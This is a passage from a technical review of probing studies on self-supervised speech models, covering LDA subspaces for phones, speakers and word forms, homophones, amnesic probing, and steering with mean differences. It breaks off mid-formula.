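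Networks don't have this near-orthogonality automatically. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, found that the main speaker and phone directions of an untrained predictive model were strongly aligned. When they removed the speaker directions one at a time, starting with those that account for the most variance, six trained models, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, kept a large share of the variance between phone means. An untrained HuBERT also kept a fairly large share in its last layers, so the architecture may contribute.

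Within each trained model, layers whose phone and speaker directions were more orthogonal tended to have higher phone accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.78 for the Transformers. Phone accuracy was more closely related to how evenly the phone means were spread over their own directions, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across all models. This fits how a probe works, because a layer whose phone means differ in only a few directions has less room to keep 39 phones apart.

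*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. Phones and speakers were largely orthogonal in all of the models, even on languages they weren't trained on. The paper also tested lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in some languages. Tones and phones were most orthogonal in Mandarin, less so in Vietnamese and least in Thai. Tones and phones are statistically dependent because some syllables allow only certain tones, and this dependence increases in the same order. The result supports the idea that independent properties get separate directions, but three languages are a small sample.

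These studies measured angles and the effects of removal, but not what the speaker subspace contained. Naowarat and colleagues found that a phone classifier still got 61% of frames right in a speaker subspace built from class means, compared with 58% in a random subspace of the same size. The angles are close to 90 degrees, but phones account for so much of the layer's variation that a small overlap is enough to identify many of them. In the speaker subspace found by LDA, phone accuracy was only 12%, because LDA suppresses variation within a speaker, which includes the differences between phones.

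### New speakers as new categories

The speaker results also show how well a subspace separates categories that were not used to fit it. All three data sets contained the same 39 phones, but the 40 speakers used to estimate the speaker subspace were different from the 40 the classifier had to tell apart. With the full layer, the classifier identified the speaker of a single frame 79.9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for always guessing the most common speaker.

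| Subspace from 40 other speakers | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47.3% | 63.0% |
| LDA | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| LEACE | 48.9% | 54.4% |
| Class means | 18.1% | 54.3% |
| Random directions | 7.5% | 77.4% |

The LDA directions are much better than random ones, so they capture some differences common to many voices, but they miss much of what distinguishes the new speakers. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the LEACE subspace from the same speakers that the classifier had to identify, both measures were close to their best possible values, so the problem was the change of speakers, not the size of the subspace.

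Liu and colleagues had already seen a similar effect. When they estimated the speaker subspace from 251 other people and removed 57 directions, the speaker classifier's error rose only to 65.5%, a smaller rise than when they removed 40 directions estimated from the speakers themselves.

Naowarat and colleagues then estimated a LEACE subspace from 1,172 speakers. With so many speakers, the number of available directions was limited by the layer's 768 dimensions, and the researchers could choose how many to keep. The last two columns show how accurately a classifier could identify phones within the speaker subspace and after that subspace was removed.

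| Directions kept | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Phones, inside | Phones, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 11.0% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 87.4% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 39.5% | 86.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 69.8% | 82.9% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 86.1% | 63.4% |

With 40 directions, using about 29 times as many speakers raised retention from 48.9% to 60.9%. The subspace needed hundreds of directions to approach the full layer's accuracy, and at that size it also contained much of the phone information. Other layers were no better. In the early layers, a subspace estimated from 40 speakers had higher retention but also higher leakage.

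### What this means for words

A language has a small, fixed set of phones, but its speakers can always learn or invent another word. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty for other open sets, such as faces. Words are probably an intermediate case. Unlike new voices, new words mostly combine a small set of familiar parts, the phones, in a new order, so directions that separate 250 Dutch words may also separate many others.

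The Dutch word-form probe was tested on new recordings of the same 250 words, so the test doesn't show whether its subspace would separate other words. The same question arises for the 100 syllable forms, which are only a sample of Dutch syllables, but not for parts of speech, which are a closed set. The word-form probe also uses 249 directions, about a third of the dimensions in a Transformer layer. A subspace that large could contain a lot of information about other properties, as the 300-direction speaker subspace did.

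To test whether the directions separate words in general, a researcher could fit LDA to 200 of the 250 words and run an ABX test on the other 50 using only the resulting 199 directions. The right baseline is 199 random directions, because random subspaces can also retain a lot of information. In HuBERT, a random 5% or so of the layer's dimensions was enough to identify 58% of phones. Comparing the word directions with directions fitted to phones would show whether they separate new words any better than the phone directions do.

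## Whether separating word forms means representing words

A word form is a sequence of phones, so a layer that represents phones and their neighbours may separate 250 Dutch words without representing any of them as a unit. A high score on the word-form probe is therefore consistent with either kind of representation.

Huo and Dunbar describe the problem using the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's terms. An occurrence of *cat* is an instance of both a sound sequence (the signifier) and a noun that refers to an animal (the signified). Nearly every word has its own sound sequence, so a probe can identify the word from the sequence alone. It can then also predict the word's grammatical class or meaning, at least for words in its training data.

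### How far phones alone could go

Eight yes-or-no distinctions are enough to tell 250 words apart, since 2⁸ is 256. Knowing one phone out of 37 gives as much information as up to 5.2 such distinctions, and the Dutch words have about six phones each.

Averaging the frames doesn't remove this information. Suppose that each frame depends only on its own phone, and that u_p is the mean vector of phone p. If a share f_wp of word w's frames belongs to phone p, the word's mean vector is

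$$m_w = \sum_{p} f_{wp}\, u_p$$

Two words then have different means if they contain different phones, or the same phones for different lengths of time.

In this simple case, the shares add up to 1, so the means of all 250 words would lie in a space of at most 36 dimensions. If each frame also held the previous and the next phone in separate subspaces, as Choi and colleagues found in 2026, the limit would be 108. LDA provides 249 directions for 250 words. If it clearly separated held-out words along many more than 108 directions, a sum of phones couldn't explain the separation. Even then, the extra directions might come from neighbouring phones changing each other's pronunciation.

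Duration is another possible cue, because the Dutch words vary widely in length. Word frequency can help indirectly through duration, because speakers tend to shorten common words. Earlier research on spontaneous English speech found that *time* is usually shorter than the rarer *thyme*, as Tseng, Ernestus and colleagues (2026) recount in *Letters hide the truth from our eyes*. The probe couldn't gain by guessing common words, because it had ten tokens of every word.

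The surrounding words can also show which word was spoken. French speakers pronounce *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") identically, so listeners rely on a word such as *le* or *les* to tell them apart. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 recordings with such nouns and verbs and trained a logistic regression to predict singular or plural from the ambiguous word's vector. In two large models of the wav2vec 2.0 family, accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers, most clearly in layer 10 of 24. The same layers drew most heavily on the word that indicates the number. A probe can therefore separate two words with the same phones from their neighbours alone. Both models had been trained further to transcribe French, which requires the correct spelling, so a model without that training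 may use the neighbours less.

### Removing phones from single frames

Huo and Dunbar (2026) tested the phone-sequence explanation directly by removing phone information from single frames of English audiobook speech and then refitting their linear word probe.

They first scaled each of the layer's 768 numbers to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A regression then predicted each frame's vector h_t from its phone label p(t). The prediction is close to the mean of all frames with that label, and the researchers subtracted it:

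$$r_t = h_t - \hat{m}_{p(t)}$$

They did this with four kinds of label: the frame's own phone, that phone with the one before it, that phone with the one after it, and all three together (a triphone). For the vowel in *cat*, the triphone version removes what frames of [æ] between [k] and [t] have in common.

In *cat*, however, the triphone is the whole word, so removing its mean could remove the word too. Huo and Dunbar therefore fitted the regression without any frame whose label covered the entire word. The mean for [kæt] then comes only from longer words, such as *scatter*. When they included those frames, accuracy dropped substantially for words of up to two phones after they removed pairs, and for words of three phones after they removed triphones, so longer words provide clearer evidence.

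Before the removal, accuracy peaked at somewhat more than 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Removing single phones didn't change the pattern across layers. Removing pairs lowered accuracy slightly more, mainly in the earlier layers. Removing triphones lowered it substantially in most layers. In the four peak layers, it fell substantially for words of three to six phones, but it stayed well above the level that guessing would reach:

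| Guess | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most common word of three phones | 14.9% |
| Most common word of four phones | 0.4% |
| Most common word of five phones | 0.1% |
| Most common word of six phones | far below 0.1% |
| Most common word for the frame's triphone | 50.3% |

The last row is the most demanding baseline, because it shows how often the triphone alone would give the right word. Accuracy above this baseline suggests that the frames contain information from beyond the three phones.

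### Phone information that survived

To check the removal, Huo and Dunbar trained another linear probe to identify the phone. Always guessing the most common phone would be right 11.6% of the time.

| Layer | Phone accuracy before | Phone accuracy after removing phones |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, convolutional output | 46% | 78% |
| HuBERT, layer 9 | 86% | 28% |
| HuBERT, layer 10 | 87% | 27% |
| wav2vec 2.0, layer 7 | 84% | 27% |
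| wav2vec 2.0, layer 8 | 84% | 27% |
| wav2vec 2.0, layer 12 | 74% | 51% |

The removal worked fairly well in the peak layers, but at HuBERT's convolutional output it made phones easier to identify. This can happen because the subtraction uses each frame's true label. If the estimated mean for [t] is slightly wrong, every [t] frame keeps the same small error, and a probe can use that error to identify the phone. Huo and Dunbar think that leaving out one-phone words distorted some of the means. When they included those words, phone accuracy fell below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both models.

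They also point out that the remaining phone accuracy was almost the same across the middle layers, while word accuracy varied considerably. The phone and word probes therefore seem to rely on different information.

The researchers didn't report a similar check for triphones. Subtracting imperfect estimates of the triphone means could leave traces of the triphone in each frame, but even traces that identified the triphone perfectly would allow only about 50% accuracy. The triphone baseline therefore accounts for much of this possible leakage.

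A more serious limit is that Huo and Dunbar stopped at sequences of three phones, because the regression becomes unreliable with longer ones. They acknowledge that the models may combine phones over a longer stretch, enough to identify a word, without representing the word independently of context. Five phones in order would identify most English words. In Choi and colleagues' tests, phones two positions away left only weak traces in a frame, but a classifier trained on thousands of frames may be able to use them.

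Frames from the same token may also appear in both the training and test sets. This is a concern because those frames share the speaker's voice and other properties that subtracting triphone means wouldn't remove.

An earlier result also fits the phone-sequence explanation. Pasad and colleagues found in 2023 that the information that identifies a word is concentrated near its centre, where a frame has the word's own phones on both sides. A frame at the edge has another word on one side. If a layer marked every frame with the word it belonged to, frames at the edges should identify the word about as well as central ones.

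Huo and Dunbar also tried a task without a word probe. They used an existing method to divide speech into likely words and group these into 13,967 clusters, using HuBERT's ninth layer. They then measured how much the phone sequences within each cluster differed, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Removing phone information first lowered this value from 0.508 to 0.463, so tokens of the same or similar words ended up together more often. Removing triphone information raised it to 0.556. Clustering evidently improved without the identity of the current phone but still depended on short phone sequences, perhaps partly because they help locate the boundaries between words.

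### A subspace trained to recognize words

If a layer contains information about words, the part of it that best separates them may show what kind of information this is. In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in the base version of wav2vec 2.0. Their linear probe turns each frame's 768 numbers into 32. They trained it on 100 hours of English audiobooks with the loss

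$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ \gamma + d(z,z^{+}) - d(z,z^{-})\right)$$

where z is the probe's output for a frame, z⁺ its output for a frame from another token of the same word, z⁻ its output for a frame from a different word, and d the cosine distance. The loss is zero once the different word is farther away than the same word by at least the margin γ. Like LDA, this brings tokens of a word together and moves different words apart, but it works with single frames and a much larger vocabulary.

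Gauthier and colleagues then used analogies to examine what the subspace had kept. They subtracted the average vector for *shirt* from the one for *shirts*, added the difference to the vector for *cheese*, and checked how close the result was to *cheeses*. The test used 753 nouns and 52 verbs. The score is the rank of the correct word among 334,008 tokens, where 0 is best and random guessing gives about 94,306.

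They also tested look-alikes, such as *though* and *those*, which differ by the same sound as a noun and its plural but are not singular and plural forms of one word. The table gives the mean ranks for layer 8, which had the best results.

| Word pairs | Full layer | Word subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns and their plurals | 6.7 | 1 |
| Look-alikes of noun plurals | 76 | 8.4 |
| Verbs and their *-s* forms | 37 | 7.9 |
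| Look-alikes of verb forms | 66 | 8.7 |

The full layer distinguishes real inflections from look-alikes much more than the word subspace does. The subspace also contains little information about whether an ending marks a noun or a verb. Using a noun pair to predict a verb form, or the reverse, worsened the rank by 34.7 places in the full layer but only 7.1 in the subspace.

The exact sound of the ending matters less in the subspace as well. English *-s* is [s] in *lips*, [z] in *daughters* and [ɪz] in *cheeses*, depending on the sound before it. Analogies from one of these endings to another often worked poorly in the full layer but well in the subspace. The subspace still held some information about the sounds. When the researchers added the plural difference to *bay*, the result was nearly always closer to *bays*, whose [z] follows the English rule for *-s*, than to *base*.

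The subspace seems to contain a simplified description of a word's sound, with little about its grammar. The step from *shirt* to *shirts* resembles the step from *cheese* to *cheeses*, which there would be no reason to expect if each word had an unrelated label. A plain copy of the phones wouldn't explain the resemblance either, because [s] and [z] would then require different steps.

The evidence has some weaknesses. All the words in the *bays* test that follow the rule end in [z], so a general preference for [z] could contribute to the result, although the same steps also predicted endings in [s]. The main results come from recordings used to train both the model and the probe. The overall trends also appeared in five hours of new speech, but the full layer's disadvantage was barely significant there (p = 0.048).

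The subspace LDA finds depends on the words it has to separate. If the list contains *bay*, *bays* and *base*, LDA has to use their endings. With 250 mostly unrelated words, it can ignore many sounds and still tell the words apart.

### Words that sound the same

Homophones seem to avoid the phone-sequence problem, since their phones can't be used to tell them apart. De Heer Kloots and colleagues built an ABX test from 2,326 triplets of Dutch words. In each triplet, all three tokens have the same phonetic transcription, but only A and X have the same spelling. The models trained on Dutch did better than the non-speech baseline.

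Many of the pairs, however, are inflected forms of one word. *Aanbelanden* ("end up") and *aanbelandden* ("ended up") differ only in tense, and *brigade* and *brigaden* only in number. A model that separates them may have picked up the tense or number from the rest of the sentence, as the French models did. This would be evidence that the model encodes grammatical information, but not that it represents the two forms as separate words. Rare words also tend to recur within one book, so A and X may share a topic or a recording session.

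De Heer Kloots and colleagues also caution that homophones with identical transcriptions may sound slightly different. Dutch *verwijd* ("widen") and *verwijt* ("reproach"), for example, both supposedly end in [t], but researchers have measured small differences in the vowel and the final consonant, which may partly reflect the spelling.

Tseng and colleagues examined how large such differences are in English. They collected 200 tokens of each word in 35 pairs with different spellings, such as *wait* and *weight*, from American television news. They converted each token, whatever its duration, into a spectrogram with 50 time steps and 21 frequency bands instead of using a speech model. They reduced the resulting 1,050 numbers to 50 with PCA, then fitted LDA and tested it on new tokens.

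| Task | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 35 pairs | 79.3% | 2.8% |
| Which of 70 words | 51.1% | 1.4% |
| Which word of a pair, duration removed | 62.5% | 50% |
| Which word of a pair, duration only | 58.1% | 50% |

LDA found the right pair 79.3% of the time and the right word 51.1% of the time, so when it had the right pair, it chose the right word in roughly 64% of cases. If it had guessed between the two words, it would have named the right word only about 40% of the time overall. When Tseng and colleagues fitted LDA to each pair separately, its accuracy was at least two standard errors above chance for all 35 pairs.

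The words differed in more than duration. The vowel starts later in *wait* than in *weight*, and the [s] of *sun* has more high-frequency energy than that of *son*. But these differences are small. For two normally distributed categories of equal size, an accuracy of 62.5% corresponds to means only 0.64 standard deviations apart. Such a difference would barely affect an ABX distance that uses all of a layer's dimensions, but LDA can find it.

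Tseng and colleagues argue that homophones are pronounced differently because their meanings differ, but there are other possible explanations. Because the split was random, the same speakers and programmes could appear in both the training and test data, and weather presenters probably say *sun* much more often than *son*. The researchers think speaker identity is unlikely to produce such consistent differences across 35 pairs. Neighbouring sounds could also matter, since *wait* often comes before *for* and *weight* before *loss*. In eight pairs, such as *knows* and *nose*, only one word has a suffix. The words in every pair are also spelled differently, so Tseng and colleagues can't rule out that literacy affects pronunciation.

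50% is too low a baseline for judging a probe fitted to separate homophones in a speech model. A fairer baseline is the accuracy of the same probe fitted to spectrograms of the same tokens.

These small differences may also matter to listeners. In *Direct cueing of word identity through word duration* (2026), Mandarin speakers heard homophones of different word frequency in a neutral phrase, with duration as the only difference in sound. The results suggest that listeners can identify the word from duration alone. If so, duration is part of what people know about a word, and a word-form probe that uses it is at least partly valid. But the experiments used a single ratio of durations, so it's unclear how far the effect extends.

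### Similar sounds and similar meanings

Earlier, *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) compared words that sound nearly the same with words that mean the same. It took synonyms from WordNet. It counted two words as near-homophones, such as *mind* and *mound*, if the number of phones that must be changed, added or removed to turn one into the other was at most 40% of the longer word's length. Only 0.1% of random pairs met this limit.

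Researchers cut each word out of its recording, to exclude the neighbouring words, and compared average vectors by cosine similarity. In every layer of six models, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, near-homophones were more similar than synonyms, and synonyms were more similar than random pairs. The order was the same when one word was English and the other came from another language.

Huo and Dunbar object that similarity computed over a whole layer can miss information held in a small subspace. If synonyms had identical values in ten of 768 equally variable dimensions and unrelated values in the rest, their cosine similarity would average only 0.013, but those ten dimensions would be enough to recognize the synonyms perfectly. Choi and colleagues themselves note that the existence of information isn't the same as the distance between representations.

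Their result therefore shows that sound is more prominent than meaning in these models, but not how much meaning a fitted probe could find. Fitted probes have the opposite weakness, because they can succeed on a task about meaning by using word identity. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on the task of classifying spoken commands by the speaker's intention. A decision tree given only how many times each word occurred in a command reached 100% accuracy on the standard split of one widely used dataset.

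### What word-form LDA can support

The word-form score of de Heer Kloots and colleagues shows that a linear projection can separate one reader's new recordings of 250 familiar forms. The lead over the non-speech baseline shows that training on speech makes the forms easier to separate. Both findings would also hold for a layer that contained only phones in context. The score is therefore evidence about word forms only in the narrow sense of sound sequences, and the term "word form" is accurate if it is not taken to mean "word".

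Huo and Dunbar's experiment strengthens the case that separating word forms takes more than short phone sequences. In the English wav2vec 2.0, word accuracy peaks in layers 7 and 8, and those layers still identify words after triphones are removed. Word forms separate best in layer 7 of the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 models, so that layer probably also combines information over more than three phones, though this is an inference from another language and another probe.

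Researchers could use the Dutch recordings to test whether separating word forms means representing words. They could estimate triphone means from other words read by the same person, then subtract them from the frames before averaging the frames and fitting LDA. They could also predict each word's mean vector from its phones, using a regression fitted to other words. If the predictions accounted for nearly all the variation between word means, little would remain for a separate representation of words to explain.

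Homophones with unrelated meanings would be a useful addition. *Leiden* ("to lead") and *lijden* ("to suffer") are both verbs and have the same phones, so inflection and grammatical class wouldn't separate them. The tokens would need similar neighbouring words, and LDA on spectrograms would provide the baseline. If LDA on the layer's activations clearly beat that baseline, the result would support the claim that the layer distinguishes the two words by more than their sound.

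Made-up words could help test whether a layer represents words or only long phone sequences. If it represents only sequences, it should separate made-up words about as well as real words with equally common phone combinations. If it also represents familiar words as units, it should separate the real words better.

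## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even if a layer represents words as units, later layers may not use that information. A probe's success depends only on the layer's vectors, not on what the model does with them. Suppose the mean vectors for [t] and [d] differ by δ, and the next layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix M. The rest of that layer then receives the difference Mδ. If Mδ is zero, the difference between the means has no effect there, however easily LDA can find it. A Transformer also adds each layer's result to its input, so unused information can pass through many layers unchanged.

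*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) found a likely case of a model not using what a probe finds. Whisper, a speech recognizer trained on audio with transcripts, sometimes writes fluent text when a recording contains no speech. The researchers trained linear probes on 800 recordings, half speech and half other sounds, focusing on sounds that had led to such false transcripts. In layers 10 to 28 of the decoder, the part that writes the text, the probes separated speech from other sounds without error, yet Whisper had transcribed both. However, the two kinds of recording came from different collections, so the probes may have relied partly on recording conditions or on the text Whisper had written.

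Information can also be decodable from a layer but account for very little of its vectors. *Beyond Decodability* examined a speech model trained further to identify speakers. Phones could still be decoded from the model's top layers, but they contributed almost nothing when the researchers reconstructed those layers' vectors from known properties of the speech. This suggests that the phone information is a remnant, but doesn't prove it, because a later computation can amplify a small difference.

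### Removing a property and measuring the effect

A more direct test is to remove the information and check whether the model performs its task worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced this test for the text model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove six grammatical properties from BERT's final vectors, then measured how accurately BERT predicted words from the altered vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Accuracy was 94% before any removal.

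| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 90% (13%) | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92% (32%) | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% (86%) | 83% | 93% |
| Start of phrase | 85% (59%) | 94% | 94% |
| End of phrase | 83% (59%) | 94% | 94% |

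A probe could find phrase boundaries, but removing them did not hurt performance on the task. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for the task (a rank correlation of about 0.09), although six cases are too few to rule out a relationship.

The result for phrases applies only to the last step of the model, since earlier layers may have used the boundaries already. It also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the experiment above. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

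### Incomplete removal and damage to other information

If a property is still readable after the removal, an unchanged output doesn't show that the model ignores that property. Removing an LDA subspace would often leave the property readable, because Naowarat and colleagues found that nearly all the phone information in HuBERT can remain readable outside that subspace.

Removing too much information is just as misleading. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT tests with different removal methods. Mean projection removes the directions along which the category means differ. The table shows word accuracy after each removal, with the random control in brackets.

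| Method | 45 part-of-speech tags | 12 part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For the 45 tags, iterative nullspace projection did less damage than its control. It used 765 projections in a 768-dimensional space, so the control destroyed nearly the whole vector, and the comparison gives no information about parts of speech. Mean projection and LEACE needed only 45 directions, and removing 45 random directions did almost no harm.

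Another check is to give the model the correct labels back and retrain the output step. If only the labels were missing, performance should recover. For the 45 tags, this brought accuracy to 96.8% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 92.2% after iterative nullspace projection. Accuracy can exceed the original 94.1% because the labels and the retraining help by themselves.

The random control doesn't match the amount of variance removed. On average, 36 random directions contain 36/768, or 4.7%, of a layer's variance. The 36 directions that separate the phone means may contain far more, so removing them could do more damage just because it changes the vectors more. A stricter control would remove directions that contain as much variance as the phone-separating ones but little information about phones.

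### Erasing gender from speech recognizers

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, applied LEACE to large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT that had been further trained to transcribe English. They erased information about the speaker's gender from each layer's output before passing it to the next layer. They then measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

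| Model | Test recordings | Before | After erasing gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | LibriSpeech audiobooks | 2.76% | 2.77% |
| HuBERT | TIMIT | 19.23% | 21.57% |
| HuBERT | LibriSpeech audiobooks | 2.07% | 2.90% |

Wav2vec 2.0 evidently transcribes speech almost as well after the speaker's gender can no longer be read linearly from its representations. Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect of removing gender as slight for both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on audiobooks. They didn't remove random directions for comparison, so it isn't clear whether HuBERT uses gender or whether the repeated changes damaged something else.

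The experiment also shows that it is hard to keep information out of a network. In the early layers, a linear probe could no longer find gender in a layer's input but could find it again in the output, while the last two layers didn't recover it. A non-linear probe could still find gender in the input of the early layers, so the information was still there to recover.

Nobody seems to have published the same test for phones or word forms in these models. De Heer Kloots and colleagues (2025) proposed removing linguistic features and measuring the effect on transcription. Huo and Dunbar removed phone information before fitting word probes, but didn't pass the altered vectors to the next layer.

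A recognizer has to distinguish [t] from [d] somewhere. To find out where, a researcher could erase the differences between phone means in layer 3, and separately in layer 7, and compare the word error rates. For a model trained without transcripts, the researcher could compare the training loss instead. If erasing phones in layer 7 makes masked frames harder to predict than a control erasure that removes the same variance, the later layers use phone information from layer 7. The researcher would have to erase this information from all frames, because the model could otherwise recover a phone from neighbouring frames.

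### Changing the information instead of removing it

Researchers can also move a vector from one category towards another, and adding the difference between the category means works better for this than following the LDA direction. In the earlier example, loudness affected both x₁ and x₂, while the phone affected only x₁. Adding the difference between the means, (6, 0), turns a [t] into a [d] of the same loudness. Adding (3, −3), which follows the LDA direction, also produces a [d], but one that is three standard deviations quieter.

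In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) used mean differences to study four language models that accept audio. The models had to judge from the speaker's voice whether a sentence was a question or a statement, or which emotion it expressed. In seven of the eleven combinations of model and recordings that the researchers could fairly test, the correct category could be read from a late layer, but the answers only partly reflected it. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio, a linear probe perfectly separated the model's vectors for questions and statements, yet the model answered "statement" every time unless the prompt described the intonation in words.

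The researchers then added the difference between the two category means to the vector from which the model produces its answer. This moved the answers in the expected direction in all 18 tests. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry recordings labelled as angry rose from 37% to 100% when they added twice the difference between "angry" and "neutral". Large additions also made the model mislabel some recordings from the opposite category, so the method biased the answers rather than restoring correct judgement.

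The later layers can therefore respond to these directions, but this doesn't show how much they rely on them in an unaltered run. Adding the direction also made DeSTA2.5-Audio more likely to answer "question", although the unaltered model never gave that answer without the written cue. Removing a direction, rather than adding it, tests whether the model needs it.

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, changed Whisper's behaviour with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector by a few active features from a large set. Adjusting some of these features reduced false detections of speech by 70%, with a negligible increase in the word error rate. This result is stronger evidence about the model's behaviour than the accuracy of a speech detector fitted to its vectors.

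Other experiments replace some of a model's activations in one run with activations from another. Glazer and colleagues used synthetic sentences in which the context suggests the wrong word, such as "white lice" in place of the expected "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of 700 cases. Replacing the activations of components in the encoder, the part that processes the audio, with activations produced by white noise restored the spoken word in 130 of those 153 cases. This suggests that context already influences word choice in the encoder. But they tried many components, and any disturbance might change the output when Whisper finds two similar words almost equally likely. Testing the same changes on sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly would show how often this happens.

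*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) applied such replacements inside the 12 Transformer layers of wav2vec 2.0. It studied assimilation, in which a sound becomes more like its neighbour, as when the [n] of *clean* sounds like [m] before *pan*. After each replacement, the researchers checked whether the recognizer's output probabilities changed at the frame where it had predicted an *m*. The same measure would also suit tests of LDA results for phones, because it shows what the recognizer does with a phone and doesn't require another probe.

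### Adding and subtracting phones

The most detailed experiments on changing phones in self-supervised models use vector arithmetic. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 phonological features on English and 95 other languages in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*. They used the same kind of analogy as in their study of phonetic context, with vectors averaged over whole phones. An analogy succeeded only if the resulting vector was closer to the target phone than a random other phone was.

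| Representation | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| Log-mel spectrum | 0% | 0% |

The models were trained only on English, and 68% of the analogies for other languages included a phone that English lacks. WavLM's score therefore can't come from memorizing English phones.

This criterion is fairly lenient. [d] and [p] each share features with [b], so a mixture of them may resemble [b] more than a random phone does, even if voicing has no consistent direction. Choi and colleagues also ran a stricter test that compares the differences between phones directly. The models still outperformed acoustic features, but the best layers were usually in the middle, whereas HuBERT and WavLM had done best in the last layer on the first test. Results also depend on how the audio is prepared. The success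 rate for English rose from 19% to 67% when the researchers cut each phone out of the recording before computing MFCCs.

In a second experiment, they turned altered vectors back into sound. They again used differences between means as vectors, for voicing and seven other features. For each of 3,000 utterances, they chose one phone and changed its frames in WavLM's last layer:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \lambda v$$

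Here v is the feature's vector and λ is a random number between −5 and 5. A vocoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct audio from WavLM's vectors, then produced the sound.

All eight vectors changed the sound as phonetics predicts. Adding more of the voicing vector to [b] made voicing start earlier, and subtracting it delayed voicing. Adding the rounding vector to [i] lowered its resonant frequencies, as rounding the lips does, although English has no rounded vowel of this kind. The effects were gradual and mostly continued beyond λ = 1. Vectors computed from MFCCs had little or no effect in the same experiment with an MFCC vocoder, even though some MFCC analogies had succeeded.

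This experiment shows that the vocoder uses what the probe finds, but not that WavLM does. The researchers changed the output of WavLM's last layer after WavLM had finished computing, so the change couldn't affect anything WavLM did. They acknowledge that some effects may come from using only one type of vocoder. *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026) has the same limitation, since it alters content and speaker dimensions and then generates sound with a separate pretrained vocoder.

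To test the speech model itself, a researcher could add the voicing vector in an earlier layer. In a recognizer, they could then check whether the transcript changes from *p* to *b*. In a model without transcripts, the prediction for a masked neighbouring frame should change towards what normally precedes or follows a [b] if the model uses the vector.

### Word error rates as indirect evidence

Another possible sign of use is that models with better-separated phones and words also transcribe speech better. In their 2025 study, de Heer Kloots and colleagues trained all four models further on 78 hours of Dutch read aloud and measured word error rates:

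| Original training | Read speech (main test) | Audiobooks | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 10.4% | 15.4% | 65.6% |
| Multilingual | 12.7% | 23.1% | 78.8% |
| English | 21.5% | 32.3% | 84.4% |
| Non-speech | 43.5% | 58.6% | 94.9% |

The Dutch model, which generally separated phones and words best, also made the fewest transcription errors. But training on Dutch could improve separation and transcription independently. For example, it could help the model learn common word sequences, which are useful for transcription whether or not the model uses the directions LDA finds. The models also differed in the amount and style of their training speech.

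Further training also changes the layers. After it, even the non-speech model transcribed more than half the words correctly on the main test, so 78 hours were enough to build much of what it had lacked. De Heer Kloots and colleagues caution that probe scores and transcription accuracy need not match, and cite studies in which models ranked very differently depending on whether they were kept fixed or trained further. Erasing phone information from one trained recognizer would be more informative than comparing four recognizers with different histories.

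### Categories that LDA misses

LDA can also fail to find information that a model uses. Suppose tokens of [t] form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two dimensions, and tokens of [d] form a thin ring of radius 5 around it. Both means are at the centre, so LDA finds no direction that separates the two phones.

No straight boundary gets more than about two thirds of these tokens right, if the phones are equally common. But the squared distance from the centre,

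$$r^2 = x^2 + y^2$$

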